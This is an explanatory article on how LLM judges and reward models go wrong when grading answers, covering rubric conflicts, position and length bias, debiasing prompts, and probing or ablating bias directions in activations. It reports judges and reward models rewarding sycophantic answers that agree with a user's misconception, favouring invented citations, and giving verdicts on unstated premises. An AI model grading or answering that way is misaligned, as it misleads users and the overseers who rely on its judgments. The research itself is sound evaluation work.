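To grade with a rubric, a judge assesses the answer on each criterion, combines those assessments, and issues a verdict. A judge that marks down every long answer as wordy goes wrong at the first step, because it misreads the concision criterion. If it instead recognizes padding but gives it little weight, it differs from the experimenter only at the second step. An experimenter can supply the correct result of one step and check whether the judge completes the rest correctly.

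| What the experimenter supplies | What the judge still has to do | Explanations left if it favors the padded exercise answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers | Read, combine, give a verdict | All of them |
| Also the finding that both are accurate and only one is concise | Combine, give a verdict | Failure to apply, or a different standard |
| Also a rule for combining the findings | Follow the rule, give a verdict | Failure to apply, or trouble following rules |

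If the padded answer loses its lead once the judge is given the finding, the judge was probably misreading the answers. Experimenters can also estimate how a judge combines criteria by fitting weights to many scores, but the estimate is only as good as their measurement of what the judge read. Supplying the findings avoids that problem.

### When a rubric picks no winner

A judge can combine criteria correctly only if the rubric determines a result, and many rubrics don't. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions what walking costs. Answer B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and nothing in it rules out either of these weightings:

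| Criterion | Met by | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under weighting 1, and B wins by the same margin under weighting 2. Let x be the list of differences between the answers, with +1 for each criterion that favors A, −1 for each that favors B and 0 for a draw. For weights w, A's lead is w·x. The rubric supports a winner only if the lead has the same sign under every weighting it permits. Here the lead ranges from −0.4 to +0.4, so a judge that picks either answer has added a premise of its own. If the judge doesn't state that premise, Pan and colleagues call the verdict silent value completion. They use the term to mean that the decision is unsupported, not to describe the judge's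 reasoning or intent.

The two exercise answers are a simpler case. They contain the same facts, so they are equally accurate, but the short one is more concise. The short answer should score higher if concision has any weight, and the two should tie if it has none. A judge that scores the padded answer higher must be misreading one of the criteria, failing to apply them, or counting something outside the rubric, such as warmth.

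### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges recognize when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. A program generates simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, and writes answers that pass or fail five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes all the required working but exceeds the nine-word limit with filler, while the other is short but omits part of the working. The first wins on completeness and the second on concision, and they tie on the other three criteria.

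The main test has 4,200 pairs of answers from 700 tasks. In 2,566 pairs, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the answers tie on every criterion, and in 1,345 the criteria conflict. Under the prompt's strict rule, the judge must pick the better answer in the first group, report ties as equal, and call every conflict undetermined. It must not invent weights or priorities, or choose the answer that wins on more criteria.

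The researchers gave judges either the full text or only the exact result for each criterion. In the second version, the judge sees a list of five results, each showing whether a criterion favors A, B or neither. The list leaves out the question, the answers and the names of the criteria, so the judge can't misread them.

Six open models, all without a reasoning phase, got every non-conflicting pair right with the exact results. They still picked winners in many conflicts:

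| Judge | Picked a winner, of 1,345 conflicts | Picked the same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| Phi-4 14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| Qwen3 8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |

*Results from Pan and colleagues, with exact criterion results and separate labels for draws and conflicts.*

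Much of this was position bias. When the researchers swapped A and B, GLM-4 chose whichever answer was labeled A in 766 conflicts. The six judges together picked the same answer in both orders only 577 times, and each time it was the answer that won more criteria. In the 518 conflicts where both answers won the same number of criteria, no judge picked the same answer in both orders. The judges appear to have fallen back on counting the criteria each answer won, which the prompt had forbidden.

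The 577 choices are slightly weaker evidence than 577 independent choices would be, because pairs with the same five results produce the same prompt. The choices come from 79 combinations of a judge and a pattern of results, though it would still be surprising for all 79 to favor the majority by chance. Other simple rules also fit some of the judges. For example, Qwen3's stable choices always matched the fourth entry in the list, but no single entry accounts for all the stable choices of Phi-4, GLM-4 or EXAONE.

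### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before its verdict nearly eliminated these violations. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 243 possible patterns of five results, using both orders, three formats and three random seeds. With reasoning on, the models picked a winner in 2 of 9,720 conflict trials and made no mistakes on the other patterns, so they weren't just calling everything undetermined.

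In one of the two violations, Qwen3 8B overlooked an entry that favored B. In the other, EXAONE wrote that the results conflicted four to one but still chose the majority's answer. This single case clearly shows a judge failing to apply a rule it was given.

With reasoning off, the same models' choices depended heavily on the format. Qwen3 8B picked a winner in 79% of conflicts when the results were given in words, 28% when they were signed numbers and 8% when they were in a table. The rule and the information were identical across formats, so the 79% can't be a fixed measure of how willing this judge is to trade one value for another. Without reasoning, it also got some of the easy patterns wrong.

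Supplying criterion results in place of the answer's text has a general weakness, which is that it turns grading into a logic puzzle. A judge may fail the puzzle because it handles short symbolic lists badly. Passing shows that a judge can follow a rule about abstract entries, but not that it would follow the rule when grading a flattering answer, because the praise that might have distracted it was removed with the text.

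### Returning to the text

With the full text, the judges without reasoning did much worse. When draws and conflicts had separate labels, they picked the right winner in only 45% to 75% of the pairs where one answer was clearly better. The same judges were right in 95% to 99% of those pairs when the prompt just asked which answer was better overall.

One likely reason is that a small misreading can change the verdict under the strict rule. If a judge wrongly credits the worse answer with better formatting, a clear win becomes a conflict, and the rule then requires the judge to withhold a verdict. A judge that only had to pick the better answer overall could make the same mistake and still be right. A low score on text with a strict rule may therefore come from many small reading errors that hardly matter in ordinary grading.

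Three models with reasoning then read the text of 400 pairs and graded each pair in both orders. Half of the pairs were conflicts. Under the strict rule, Qwen3 8B picked a winner in 84 of the 400 conflict trials and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. GPT-6.1 Sol never picked a winner in a conflict trial, and it was right in all 400 of the other trials. If a judge this accurate mishandles a conflict between criteria, the logic is unlikely to be the cause.

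The researchers also removed the rule and asked GPT-6.1 Sol for the five comparisons and an overall assessment. The model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 conflict trials (44%), although its own comparisons showed a conflict in every one. It picked a winner more often when the conflict was more one-sided, in 5% of one-to-one conflicts, 66% of two-to-one conflicts and 96% of four-to-one conflicts. Whenever it picked a winner in an uneven conflict, it chose the answer that had won more criteria.

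In 119 of these trials, or 29.8% of all the conflicts, GPT-6.1 Sol never stated what decided the conflict. In 52 others it gave a premise, for example that one answer won more criteria, and five replies were ambiguous. But the prompt allowed an explanation without requiring one, and 52 of the 119 replies contained no prose. The 29.8% therefore measures how often a strong judge leaves out its trade-off when the prompt doesn't ask for it, which is useful to know because most grading prompts don't ask.

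### Pressure to choose

A judge can pick a winner from an incomplete rubric without breaking a rule. Pan and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to ask the six judges without reasoning which answer was better overall, and allowed a tie. On a subset of 849 conflicts, the judges picked a winner 97% to 100% of the time, which the prompt permitted. Someone who hires a grader to compare two answers usually wants to know which is better, and may see "undetermined" as an evasion.

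The labels a judge can choose from also affect how often it picks a winner. Under the strict rule, with exact results shown, five of the six judges picked fewer winners when conflicts had their own label instead of sharing "tie" with draws. Mistral's rate of picking a winner on the 849 conflicts fell from 36% to 14%, though GLM-4's rose from 72% to 78%. An experimenter who offers only "A", "B" and "tie" may therefore mistake a problem with the labels for a failure to follow the rubric.

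Going with the majority of criteria is also a sensible guess about what people want. The researchers checked this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared conversations with AI models on four criteria and then named an overall winner. When three criteria favored one side and one favored the other, people who named a winner chose the majority's side 96% of the time. When two criteria favored one side, one favored the other and the fourth was a draw, the paper's figures imply that they did so about 87% of the time. A judge that follows the majority when no rule forbids it is applying a standard that differs from the strict one and is arguably better.

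The alternative is to write the trade-off into the rubric. For HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues let each of the four criteria count for between 20% and 40%. A lone dissenting criterion can then weigh at most 0.40, so the other three lead by at least 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20 and always win. If the rubric lets safety count for up to 55% and safety is the lone dissenter, the lead can be as low as 1 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.10, and the rubric produces no verdict.

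Allowing weights of 20% to 40% raised the share of the 30,425 comparisons that had a winner only from 78.0% to 80.5%, because the criteria seldom conflicted three to one. Among the newly decided comparisons where people had named a winner, the rule picked a different result 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where the criteria hadn't conflicted. Declaring the weights makes a verdict easier to check but can't guarantee that people will agree with it.

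### Whose reading counts as correct

TradeoffBench can supply correct criterion results because a program checks them. For most answers, somebody has to judge whether the text is helpful or padded, and people disagree. Pan and colleagues measured the effect with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference.

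The researchers applied the strict rule to the human ratings, without using any AI judges. With a person's own ratings of the three criteria, the rule contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6%. With the average ratings of the other three people, it contradicted the same person's preference in 780, or 28.8%. The rule was the same each time, and using just one other person's ratings gave a similar result, so the increase came entirely from using other people's ratings and not from averaging them.

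The 0.6% probably makes combining criterion ratings into an overall preference look easier than it is, because people who rate both together may adjust one to fit the other, as in the halo effect. Even so, an AI judge whose verdict differs from a person's may have followed the rubric perfectly but read the answers differently.

Pan and colleagues separated the two steps for an AI judge using the 73 MultiPref pairs on which all four people agreed about the direction of every criterion. GPT-6.1 Sol read the full answers and either rated the criteria itself or received the human results. This is a better test than TradeoffBench's bare lists because the judge still sees the answers.

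| Criterion results | Instruction | Picked a winner in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | None about trade-offs | 36 of 37 |
| The judge's own | Strict rule | 0 of 38 |
| Supplied by people | None about trade-offs | 36 of 45 |
| Supplied by people | Strict rule | 0 of 46 |

*GPT-6.1 Sol in both answer orders, from Pan and colleagues. With the judge's own results, the conflicts are those it reported.*

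When the judge was given the human results, its verdict was correct in all 100 trials without a conflict. When it rated the criteria itself, its verdict matched the human results in only 62 of 100 trials under one instruction and 50 of 100 under the other. So the judge could combine criteria, but its ratings often differed from those of four people who agreed with one another. It also picked a winner in 16 of the 45 trials where all four people saw a conflict and the strict rule applied, and each of those verdicts followed from its own ratings.

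The judge may have chosen a winner first and then rated the criteria to match. If the strict rule had caused this, the judge should have reported fewer conflicts under it, since that would have left it freer to pick its winner. It reported 38 conflicts with the rule and 37 without it. An overall impression could still have influenced its ratings both times. Making a judge commit to its notes on each answer before scoring reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an impression can form while the judge is reading.

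Many grading systems never check whether the verdict follows from the ratings. In Soumik's rubric prompts, for example, the judge scored five criteria from 1 to 5 and then gave its verdict in a separate field, but nothing required the two to agree. Contradictions may be rare, though. On 700 MultiPref pairs under the strict rule, Qwen3 8B picked a winner in 7 of the 196 trials where its ratings conflicted, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in none of its 146 such trials.

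### Telling the judge to ignore a cue

The other intervention leaves every step to the judge and adds an instruction, such as "ignore praise" or "prefer the true answer to the agreeable one". If the bias disappears, the judge evidently could already score properly, since an instruction about flattery adds no knowledge of medicine or arithmetic.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this experiment on the preference model behind Claude 2, a reward model trained on human and AI preferences. When a user stated a misconception, the model sometimes scored an answer that agreed with the user above one that corrected them. The researchers created what they called a "non-sycophantic" version by adding a request for truthful answers, and an assistant's acknowledgment of it, before the conversation to be scored, without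 changing the model itself.

A deliberately sycophantic language model then wrote 4,096 answers to each of 266 misconceptions, and each scorer selected the answer it rated highest. The prompted scorer selected truthful answers more often than the unprompted one, but both did much worse than an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers above sycophantic ones. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the unprompted scorer's selections were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal scorer, which sometimes had no truthful answer to select.

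The improvement shows that the model could make distinctions that its unprompted scores didn't reflect. But the added request also changed what counted as a good answer. Agreement serves users less well when they have asked for the truth, so a model that rewards pleasing the user would also change its scores. And the instruction couldn't help where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2, a closely related model, rated them to be true, so the hardest were the ones it tended to accept.

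### Checking that there was a bias to remove

In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to judge which of two job interviews was more likely to involve AI. To prevent a preference for longer texts, they told the judges to ignore the length of the conversation. With this instruction, longer interviews did very slightly worse than shorter ones, and they concluded that the instruction was effective.

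Every prompt included the instruction, so nobody knows what the judges would have done without it. Soumik tested padded pairs on the same two models without any such instruction, which allows a rough comparison, though the tasks differ. Llama strongly preferred the padded answers, but GPT-4o had no clear preference, so there may have been little length bias in GPT-4o for the instruction to remove. In several rationales from the interview study, the judges treated polished, detailed replies as a sign of AI, which would count against longer interviews whatever the prompt said about length.

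The same study found that the judges favored interviews with longer individual turns, and that this effect was stronger than the effect of total length. The instruction mentioned only the length of the conversation, so the judges may have followed it exactly and still responded to the closely related feature of turn length.

### A test with a control

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared prompts with and without a warning that described a particular bias and told the judge to disregard it. Their three judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. In one set of pairs, a language model had added invented citations to the incorrect answers. In another, it had laid out wrong solutions to mathematics problems professionally.

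| Judge | Invented citations | Longer answers | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% → 90.6% | 94.0% → 95.2% | 97.6% → 96.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% → 82.8% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 95.2% → 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% → 74.8% | 76.4% → 75.4% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

*Correct choices without and with a warning, from Yin and colleagues, on 500 items per bias.*

The warning helped a lot with citations but hardly at all with length or formatting. The ordinary prompt already included general advice to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias, but this was not enough to protect judges from invented citations. Yin and colleagues hypothesize that models already have knowledge about biases but do not activate it by default.

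A judge may be able to correct for a bias even if warning it about the bias doesn't help. Gemma's accuracy on longer answers stayed near 76% with the warning, but rose to 91.6% when the model critiqued its own verdict for length bias and then chose again. Those items were mathematics problems, so some of the gain may have come from working through the problem a second time.

For citations, the warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 wrong choices, while the critique corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude typically recognized that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on autism had confirmed. Claude called the paper fraudulent but still defended the answer that repeated its claim, because that answer addressed the question more directly. Claude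 clearly knew the claim was false, but either failed to apply that knowledge or took the question to be about what the paper had claimed rather than what was true.

### Overcorrection

In the sets for citations, confident wording and formatting, the cue was always on the wrong answer. A judge that reacted to the warning by rejecting every answer with a citation would have scored 100% on the citation set without checking any facts. The warning encouraged this because it also included a statement that a casual answer without references might be correct, and in this set that answer was always correct. The researchers had also made some correct answers sound hesitant, so a judge could succeed by choosing the more hesitant one.

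An experimenter can detect overcorrection by putting the cue on the better answer in half of the pairs:

| | Cue on the better answer | Cue on the worse answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Warning, judge ignores the cue | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Warning, judge overcorrects | 60% | 90% | 75% |

*Invented accuracy figures.*

If the cue appears only on worse answers, the overcorrecting judge scores highest, at 90%. Including pairs with the cue on the better answer shows that the warning reversed the judge's bias without changing its overall accuracy. Overcorrection is a realistic worry because the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to reject invented citations even without a warning.

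Testing the same pairs without citations would also help. If Gemma picks the correct answer 75% of the time on those pairs, a warning that raises its accuracy from 51% to 75% has restored what it could already do. If it picks the correct answer only 60% of the time, most of the improvement must come from treating citations as a sign of error.

### Teaching the criterion instead of revealing it

A judge may learn a concept from a detailed warning that was only meant to remind it of that concept. The warning about citations in Yin and colleagues' study explains that academic jargon doesn't make an answer more correct. Any large model surely knew that, but a small judge that doesn't know padding is a flaw could learn it from a similar warning and then score better. The experimenter should therefore check beforehand, in a fresh conversation and without the explanation, that the judge can tell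 padded answers from concise ones.

Shorter instructions give the judge less new information, but they may also improve its accuracy less. Yin and colleagues tried a critique in which Claude looked for "any systematic bias" without being given a type. On longer answers, its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the critique named length. On citations, it rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, compared with 84.4% with the specific critique. They consider the general critique nearly as effective as the specific one, which was true for some biases, but it achieved only a small part of the gain on these two. An experimenter who names every cue in the prompt will learn little about how the judge handles cues that nobody anticipated.

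Choosing which cue to name can be difficult. For the exercise answers, "ignore length" is the wrong instruction because the rubric includes concision, and a judge that ignores length has less reason to prefer the short answer. "Do not reward repetition" is better, but the judge could still reward the compliment at the start.

Even a well-chosen instruction can't show whether the judge missed the padding or noticed it but failed to mark the answer down, because the instruction both draws attention to the padding and tells the judge what to do about it. The experimenter can separate these effects by pointing out the padding without saying how to score it, for instance with a neutral note that the second half of the answer repeats the first.

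## Reading the judge's internal activations

Notes about padding, requests for faults and instructions to ignore a cue all add words to the prompt, which changes the grading that the experimenter wants to explain. An experimenter who has a copy of the judge, and not just access to its replies, can leave the prompt unchanged and examine what the model computes while it scores.

### Probes and steering

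A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every word or word fragment as an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, has 40 layers, and each activation contains 5,120 numbers. The activation at the end of the prompt matters most here because the model computes its verdict from it.

To train a probe, the experimenter records this activation, h, for many pairs of answers and labels each pair with the better answer. A logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that make

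Pr(A is better) = σ(w·h + b)

match the labels as closely as possible. The experimenter tests the probe on pairs that were not in its training set. If it picks the better answer well above chance, the activations contain information about which answer is better, whatever verdict the judge gave. Nobody has asked the judge anything, so a leading question or extra reasoning can't explain the result. The method also works on reward models.

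A probe only reads activations. To find out whether they affect the verdict, the experimenter has to change them while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv. Ablation removes the component of h along v. If v has length 1, this gives h − (v·h)v. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h is 2.6 and ablation leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. Patching replaces h with an activation recorded on a different prompt.

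All of this requires the model's weights, so outside researchers can't do it with proprietary judges such as Claude.

### Fifty judges and misleading answers

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on 50 generative judges, nearly all with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of how well judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. In each adversarial pair, the worse answer is designed to look better. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel position bias. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time on the adversarial pairs, although the median judge reached 89% on easy pairs.

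The researchers used two kinds of probe. The lens probe uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's own final step to the activation at each layer to estimate the verdict the model would give if it stopped there. For Mistral Small this produces 40 numbers, and the probe learns one weight for each, plus a constant. The activation probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers.

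| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Lens probe | 75.8% |
| Activation probe | 84.6% |
| Lens probe after removing surface features | 61.0% |
| Activation probe after removing surface features | 68.6% |
| Same activation probe with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

*Averages over 50 judges on adversarial LLMBar, from Mukherjee and Sitaram.*

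The 84.6% is less impressive given that always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. A judge's activations almost certainly reflect length, so a probe could do nearly as well by learning only that shorter answers win on this benchmark. The lens probe did worse than the shorter-answer rule.

To remove the influence of length, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting such as lists and bold type. They used regression to subtract what these features predicted in the activations, then trained the probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, which left about half of the original margin over chance.

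They also repeated the procedure with randomly shuffled labels. A probe can fit its training labels by chance, and a mistake such as testing it on the training pairs would make that fit look like a real result. The probe scored 50.7% with shuffled labels, so neither problem explains the 68.6% it scored with the real ones.

Regression removes only the part of an activation that rises or falls in proportion to a feature. Suppose four pairs differ in length by −200, −10, 10 and 200 words, and one number in the activation is −1 when answer A is shorter and +1 when it is longer. Subtracting the best-fitting line leaves about −0.05 for the pair that differs by 200 words and 0.95 for the pair that differs by 10, so the remainder still shows which answer is longer when the lengths are close. Another control addresses this by using a subset of pairs balanced for length, where a rule based on length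 should score about 50%. On that subset, the probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdicts 48.2%.

Removing surface features can also remove information about quality. If the shorter answer is better in 80% of pairs, anything in the activations that correlates with quality also correlates with length, and the regression subtracts the part they share. The 68.6% may therefore understate how much information about quality the activations contain.

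Mukherjee and Sitaram report as a further control that the activation probe beat the lens probe on seven of eight benchmarks, and conclude that the lens probe misses some of the available information. That is probably right, but the full activations also contain more information about length, so the comparison doesn't help to separate content from surface features.

### When length predicts the label

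The probe's advantage varies a great deal between benchmarks. For each of the eight benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier on answer lengths alone and used its accuracy to measure how well length predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict in one order | Verdict averaged over both orders | Lens probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
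| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

*Accuracy against human labels, averaged over 50 judges, from Mukherjee and Sitaram.*

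The probe improves more on the judge's single-order verdict on benchmarks where length better predicts the label, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that surface features distort the judge's output and that the probe recovers the information this hides. But a probe trained on human labels could produce the same correlation by using length wherever it predicts those labels. On RewardBench 2, removing the surface features left the probe only about 9 points above its shuffled control. This is inconclusive because surface features alone predict 98% of the labels there, so removing them must also remove most of the information about quality.

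Much of the probe's advantage comes from comparing it with a verdict that still has position bias. Against the averaged verdict, the lens probe gains 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2. On the other six benchmarks it gains about 5 points or fewer, and on two of those it does slightly worse than the verdict. On most of the benchmarks, then, there is little sign that the judges know more than they express. On JudgeBench, for example, both the judges and the probe are barely above chance.

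The researchers also tried two tasks in which judges score one answer at a time against a rubric. They argue that reading the activations should not help here, because length and position cannot influence the choice when there is no second answer to compare. It did not help on either set of 80 human-scored answers in Indian languages. The judges' scores had correlations of −0.006 and 0.013 with the human scores, and the probe's scores had correlations of 0.017 and −0.053.

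Mukherjee and Sitaram count this as a successful prediction, but the result fits a simpler explanation. Neither the judges' scores nor anything the researchers read from the activations was related to the human scores, which would also happen if the judges knew the languages poorly or the human scores were very noisy. A judge can also still reward length when scoring a single answer. In 2025, Peng Lai and colleagues found that combining score information from several layers brings single-answer scores closer to human ones, so the lack of an advantage here is probably not general.

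### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to run together, and make only two of them.

| Claim | Suitable test | Do they make it? |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about which answer is better | Train a probe and test it on new pairs | Yes |
| Changing the activations changes the verdict | Patch, steer or ablate while the judge runs | Yes |
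| The judge used the information that the probe reads | Remove exactly that information and see whether ordinary verdicts change | No |

The evidence for causal influence comes from a patching experiment on 41 of the judges. The researchers ran each judge on a pair of answers, then copied in an activation from a run with the two answers swapped. For the median judge, patching about 58% of the way through the layers was enough to flip most verdicts, whereas the logit lens did not reveal the final verdict until about 91%. These depths are approximate because the researchers tried only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

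They also cut position bias by 33% to 54% by switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Switching off randomly chosen heads cut it by about 3%. Removing an activation direction associated with length changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. But the judges did not agree with human labels more often than before.

This last result is a problem for a simple account in which the judge identifies the better answer but a preference for length overrides it. If nothing else were involved, removing that preference should have led the judge to choose the better answer. Perhaps the ablation also damaged something useful, or another cue replaced length. The judges may also never have turned the decodable information into a preference.

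None of these interventions isolates the information that the probe reads. Patching replaces the whole activation, while the ablations target position and length. So the researchers know that the activations contain information about quality and that changing the activations changes verdicts, but not that the information about quality affects the verdicts. How early a judge's verdict can be flipped also has almost no correlation with how much its probe gains (0.06). For this reason Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid saying that a judge "knows" which answer is better.

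The missing experiment is to ablate the probe's direction during ordinary grading. If a judge that is usually right on easy pairs then started making mistakes, that would show it had been using that direction or something closely tied to it. If its verdicts stayed the same, the direction would contain information that the judge doesn't need. Steering along the direction would be weaker evidence, because a large enough push can change a verdict through a mechanism the judge doesn't normally use.

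A developer who only wants better verdicts doesn't need to know whether the judge uses the information the probe reads. With 256 human labels per benchmark, Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the lens probe with a prompt telling the judge to disregard length and position. Across six judges and four benchmarks, average accuracy was 56.8% for ordinary verdicts, 61.7% with the instruction and 68.2% with the probe. The probe's advantage was on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, the two benchmarks where it could have learned to rely on length.

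### Steering towards and away from a bias

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked in the judge's activations for cues it should ignore, rather than for the quality it should respond to. They took answers to 4,500 questions and made a favorable and an unfavorable version of each for seven kinds of cue. Some versions add a label, such as "GPT-2:" in front of the answer or a note that most reviewers disliked it. Others change the tone, length or citations while keeping the facts.

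They then looked for a direction for each cue in three open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt for the original answer and for the altered one, and subtracted one from the other.
2. They kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points out of ten.
3. They summarized the remaining differences as a single direction, in several ways. One takes a kind of average that is resistant to outliers, and another trains a classifier to separate altered answers from originals.

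Adding the direction while the judge read an unaltered answer changed its score as the cue would have. Subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer returned the score close to the original. Random directions of the same size changed scores by at most about a tenth as much.

A random direction is a fairly weak control because, among thousands of dimensions, it is almost unrelated to anything the model computes. Xu and colleagues therefore also steered with the direction for a different cue as a stricter control. It had 40% to 50% of the effect of the right direction, and about three to four times the effect of a random one. The directions are evidently not interchangeable, but they seem to share a component.

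The common component may come from how the researchers selected their pairs. They kept only cases in which the score had moved a lot, so the difference between the activations includes whatever accompanies a low score, as well as the judge's response to the cue. Steering along such a direction would lower scores even if the direction had nothing to do with reviewers or authors. For the note about disapproving reviewers, the researchers steered at layer 31 of a 32-layer model, so late that the steering could affect little besides the score.

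Xu and colleagues claim "interventional sufficiency", meaning that shifting the judge's activations along the direction is enough to produce or undo a biased score. They don't claim that biased scores normally arise this way.

They also used the directions to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. They measured success with AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen lowered score as more suspect than a randomly chosen fair one. Guessing gives 0.5. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions or train the predictor, a simple predictor based on the activations reached 0.82, while a language model that saw only the text reached about 0.63.

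The gap probably overstates the advantage of activations. The activation predictor was trained on examples of this judge's failures, whereas the text model had seen none. A text classifier trained on the same examples might have narrowed the gap. The new benchmarks also reused the same seven kinds of cue. Still, a more elaborate predictor using additional activation features fell from 0.93 during development to 0.75 on the new benchmarks, so the simple directions seem to capture the part of the signal that generalizes.

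These directions show that a judge registers a label while it scores, which a reader could not learn from a rationale that omits the label. They don't show that the judge recognized the quality of the answer or that it was wrong to react to the label. Human raters found the labelled and original answers equally good, but they saw both versions side by side and could tell that the text was the same. The judge saw only one version, with a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. The published prompts have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges did not see the questions, they had good reason to rely on the notes.

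### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed bias directions from five reward models. To find the direction for length, they averaged the last-layer activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. In many reward models the last step is a weighted sum, r = u·h, so ablating p changes the reward to

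r′ = u·h − (p·h)(u·p)

This only stops the last step from giving any weight to p and adds no information. If a reward model then ranks answers better, its last layer already contained the information needed to do so.

For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math questions, the researchers compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one more than twice as long.

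| Reward model | Picks the correct answer, similar length | Picks the correct answer, long version |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

*Before and after ablating the length direction, from Fein and colleagues.*

AllenAI-Llama-8B could usually recognize a correct answer but marked long ones down, and ablating the length direction removed most of this penalty. This is about as close as a reward model can come to knowing a value and failing to apply it. DeBERTa, a much older model, seemed to be good at picking long correct answers, but only because it favored length. After the same ablation, it could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The ablation therefore distinguishes a judge with hidden knowledge from one with none.

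The long answer is always correct in this design, so a change that gave every long answer a bonus would also have improved AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy. But its accuracy on long answers rose towards its accuracy on short ones without passing it, which suggests that ablation made the model neutral about length.

Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options, to multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the right option highest without the suggestion. When the suggested option was wrong, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers computed a direction from answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, and ablated it.

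The rate of giving in to a wrong user fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on questions from BigBench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but for AllenAI-Llama-8B on multiple-choice questions from GSM8K, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the reward model also became less likely to accept a correction when it was wrong and the user was right. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, that rate dropped from 96.3% to 27.6%.

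The ablated direction evidently represents agreement with the user, whether the user is right or wrong, and a reward model needs some way to distinguish the two cases. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to separate them using last-layer activations. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.61 for four of the models and 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating long answers from short ones. Most of these models could pick the right option when the prompt didn't suggest one, but when it did, a simple classifier could barely distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones using the last layer.

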